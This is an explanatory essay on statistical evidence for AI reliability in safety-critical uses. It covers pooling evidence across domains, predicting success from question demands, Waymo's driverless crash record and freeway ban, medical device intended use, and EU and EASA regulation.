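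Very reliable software is still possible. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that had a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, and operating records confirmed that they met it for years. A popular chatbot could build up a record much faster, since it may answer 30,000 medical questions in an hour. But nobody tells its developer which answers gave parents the wrong dose, whereas a telephone company notices when a switch goes down.

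The target also depends on what the software replaces. Littlewood and Strigini note that surgeons fail fairly often, so even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients. If nurses misjudge 5% of emergencies, a hospital can show that a model does better by testing it on a few hundred emergencies, and the figure of 1 in 10,000 is irrelevant.

### Borrowing evidence from other domains

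Testing each domain separately ignores whatever the domains have in common. If a model rarely fails in adult cardiology or adult neurology, an auditor would reasonably expect it to do well on adult kidney disease and might accept fewer tests there.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, make this reasoning explicit. They divide a model's uses into domains and each domain into subdomains. The success rates of the subdomains in one domain scatter around a shared mean μ, and a number ν describes how tightly they cluster. After C successes in N tests of one subdomain, the expected success rate there, for given μ and ν, is

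(μν + C) / (ν + N).

So the results from neighbouring subdomains act like ν extra tests. The value of ν is estimated from the data, and it is large when the subdomains tested so far have similar success rates.

Suppose results in the adult specialties lead an auditor to expect a failure rate of 0.1%, with a ν of 10,000. The model then handles 500 paediatric cases without a mistake. Those cases alone would put an upper limit of 0.6% on the failure rate in children. Adding the evidence from the adult specialties lowers that limit to about 0.15%. Without it, reaching the same limit would take 2,000 paediatric cases without a mistake.

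Suppose instead that the model fails on three of the 500 children. Its failure rate in the sample is 0.6%, but the pooled estimate is only 0.12%, because the 10,000 borrowed cases outweigh the 500 real ones. A full analysis would lower ν after such a result, but only a little if many adult specialties agreed closely. If children really are different, pooling has hidden the problem the test was meant to find.

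Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues allow this borrowing of evidence only within a domain. They treat broad domains such as law and coding as independent, reasoning that the two rely on different skills, so failures in one are weak evidence about the other. On that assumption, a developer has to collect the full amount of evidence for each domain. They also repeat the analysis with different starting beliefs and report the range of results, so that an auditor can see how much of the conclusion came from the data.

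### Predicting success from what a question demands

It may be better to group questions by what they demand than by subject. Calculating a paediatric dose and converting currency both require multiplication, while two questions about children may have nothing else in common. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces 18 scales for rating a question's demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and the ability to pick out relevant information. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more". A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on all 18 scales. The group then gave the questions to 15 models and, for each model, trained a simple program to predict from the ratings which questions that model would answer correctly.

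They scored these predictions by how often a question the model got right had received a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The average score was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of the training, and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out of the training. Using a model's overall accuracy as the prediction scores 0.5, no better than guessing, because it gives every question the same chance.

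The decline from 0.84 to 0.75 comes from moving further from the tested cases. Zhou and colleagues attribute it mainly to gaps in the data, since 20 benchmarks don't contain every combination of demands, and they expect better coverage to close most of the gap. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version that *Nature* published in 2026, gives an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. GPT-4o answered 71% of the original questions correctly, so a program that always predicted success would have been right equally often on those questions.

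Several papers from 2026 extend the approach. Many of them build on *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams. In a common version, the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 2 and the question is two levels easier than the model's ability, the chance is 98%. As *SkillEval* (2026) notes, this version learns a and b from past answers to each question, so it can't make a prediction for a question that nobody has asked before. The newer methods estimate the difficulty from the question itself. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) does this for coding tasks, using features such as how easy it is to check the result. *Beyond Scores* (2026) links mathematics questions to detailed abilities and predicts success across benchmarks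 better than overall accuracy does. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) finds that methods of this kind often greatly improve predictions when there are many untested tasks.

They are much less useful for proving a very low failure rate. With a = 2 in the formula, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 requires a question 4.6 levels below the model's ability, on a scale of only about five levels. The prediction then depends on the assumed shape of the curve in a region with hardly any data, and models sometimes fail on very easy questions. Even on familiar tasks, the predicted chances in the study by Zhou and colleagues were off by about one percentage point on average, which is a hundred times the hospital's target.

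A hospital could still use such predictions to decide where to test. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) asked 410 employees in six occupational domains which abilities mattered most in their work, and compared the answers with profiles of six AI systems. They argue that a weaker system with predictable failures can be easier to deploy than a stronger one with unpredictable failures, because people know when to step in. But they propose using their scores to choose candidates for a pilot, not to replace it.

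All of these methods need an assumption about which cases resemble each other. Without it, the no-free-lunch argument applies to the auditor as well as to the learner. If the auditor treats the failure rates in 40 domains as independent, clean tests in 39 of them provide no information about the fortieth. An auditor who assumes that the domains are alike can learn a lot from a few tests, but may be wrong about a domain that differs. The only protection is to run enough tests in the new domain to outweigh the evidence borrowed from the others.

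### Where a vehicle may drive

Safety-critical industries mostly avoid the problem by claiming less. The maker of a self-driving car specifies an *operational design domain*, the conditions the car is designed for, such as certain road types, areas, speeds and weather. The evidence then has to cover only those conditions, and the car shouldn't drive itself outside them.

The robotaxi company Waymo has one of the largest bodies of evidence for any AI system in a safety-critical job. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 that human drivers would have had in the same areas. The cars had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58.

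The evidence is much thinner for some individual cities. In three of them, Waymo's cars had no crashes with serious injuries at all, so the rule of three applies directly:

| City | Miles driven (millions) | Human rate per million miles | 95% upper limit for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The clean record in Los Angeles shows that the cars do better than human drivers. The distance driven in Atlanta is too short to show this, because human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over it, and would have had none about 15% of the time. The cars are still very likely safer in Atlanta too, since the same kind of car drives on broadly similar streets in all these cities. Using the other cities' records as evidence about Atlanta is called pooling, and the assumption that the cities are similar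 enough is easy to defend here.

Pooling results across cities can also hide a poor result in one of them. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Across four cities, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, but in Austin their rate was higher. Waymo's newer figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two results don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and kinds of crash.

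Freeways were a separate problem. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action. Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

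The ban is compatible with the good safety figures. Waymo's comparison uses human crash rates on surface streets and leaves out freeways, so 271 million miles provide little evidence of how its cars handle a closed lane at freeway speed. Injury statistics also don't count failures like these, which, according to Waymo, caused no injuries or collisions, Fortune reported in November 2026. The regulator was able to remove one part of the operational design domain and leave the rest because the permit distinguishes between types of road. The repeat incidents also support Littlewood and Strigini's warning that a repair needs its own evidence.

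Waymo describes its crash figures as a check after the fact. To decide whether its cars are ready, it uses a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A hospital's safety case for triage might combine a test on 30,000 past patients, a rule that sends all infants to a doctor, software that blocks excessive doses, and a plan for reviewing missed emergencies. Each safeguard reduces how much evidence the hospital needs about the model itself. If doctors see every infant, the hospital needs no evidence about how the model treats infants, although it does need evidence that the rule catches all of them.

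### What a medical product is for

Medical regulators limit claims in a similar way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a device against its *intended use*, the purpose for which the manufacturer offers it. A tool for finding breast cancer on screening mammograms needs evidence only about that task.

A Swedish trial provides strong evidence for one such use. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists without it (Gommers et al., 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…*). The radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and raised no more false alarms. Because the trial measured the radiologists and the software together, its results also reflect any good advice from the software that the radiologists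 ignored.

Even this trial was too small to establish whether using AI reduces the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings. These cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. If about two women in a thousand have such a cancer, each half of the trial would contain about a hundred cases. Two counts of that size typically differ by about 14 through chance alone, so a difference of 12 is unremarkable. The number of cancers matters more than the number of women, just as the number of construction zones matters more than the number of miles driven.

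For general-purpose models, there is far less evidence about named clinical uses. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, the study of respiratory questions, covers only 150 responses from each model. ChatGPT-5.5's advice was not urgent enough in seven. If the 150 responses were independent, its true rate of such failures is probably between 2% and 9%, and the test can't firmly establish that it differs from Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had 14. Any repeated questions would widen that range. Supporting a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have taken 30,000 responses, 200 times as many, with no failures.

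Researchers could test a general-purpose model in a trial like the Swedish one. They could randomly assign 100,000 patients with respiratory symptoms to triage with or without ChatGPT, and the result would be as good as for a specialised tool. But a trial that counts cancers between screenings has to run until the next screening, and by then the developer of a general-purpose model has probably replaced it. The maker of a narrow device can keep one version on the market while researchers collect the evidence.

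Regulators have so far dealt with breadth mainly by attaching strict requirements to particular uses. A chatbot offered for general conversation, with no medical claims, generally falls outside the FDA's device review, even if many people ask it about chest pain. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2024 that asks applicants to define an operational design domain for the learned component and show that their data cover it. That works for a component that recognises runways, but nobody could write such a definition for every question a chatbot might receive.

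The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers must document their models and give information to companies that build on them, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. These rules don't require developers to prove that a model is reliable in each domain where people might use it. The Act's accuracy requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include those for triaging emergency patients. These requirements relate to a system's intended purpose and take effect in stages. A hospital that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a triage system can become the system's provider under the Act, and would then have to produce evidence about triage that the chatbot's developer did not have to collect.
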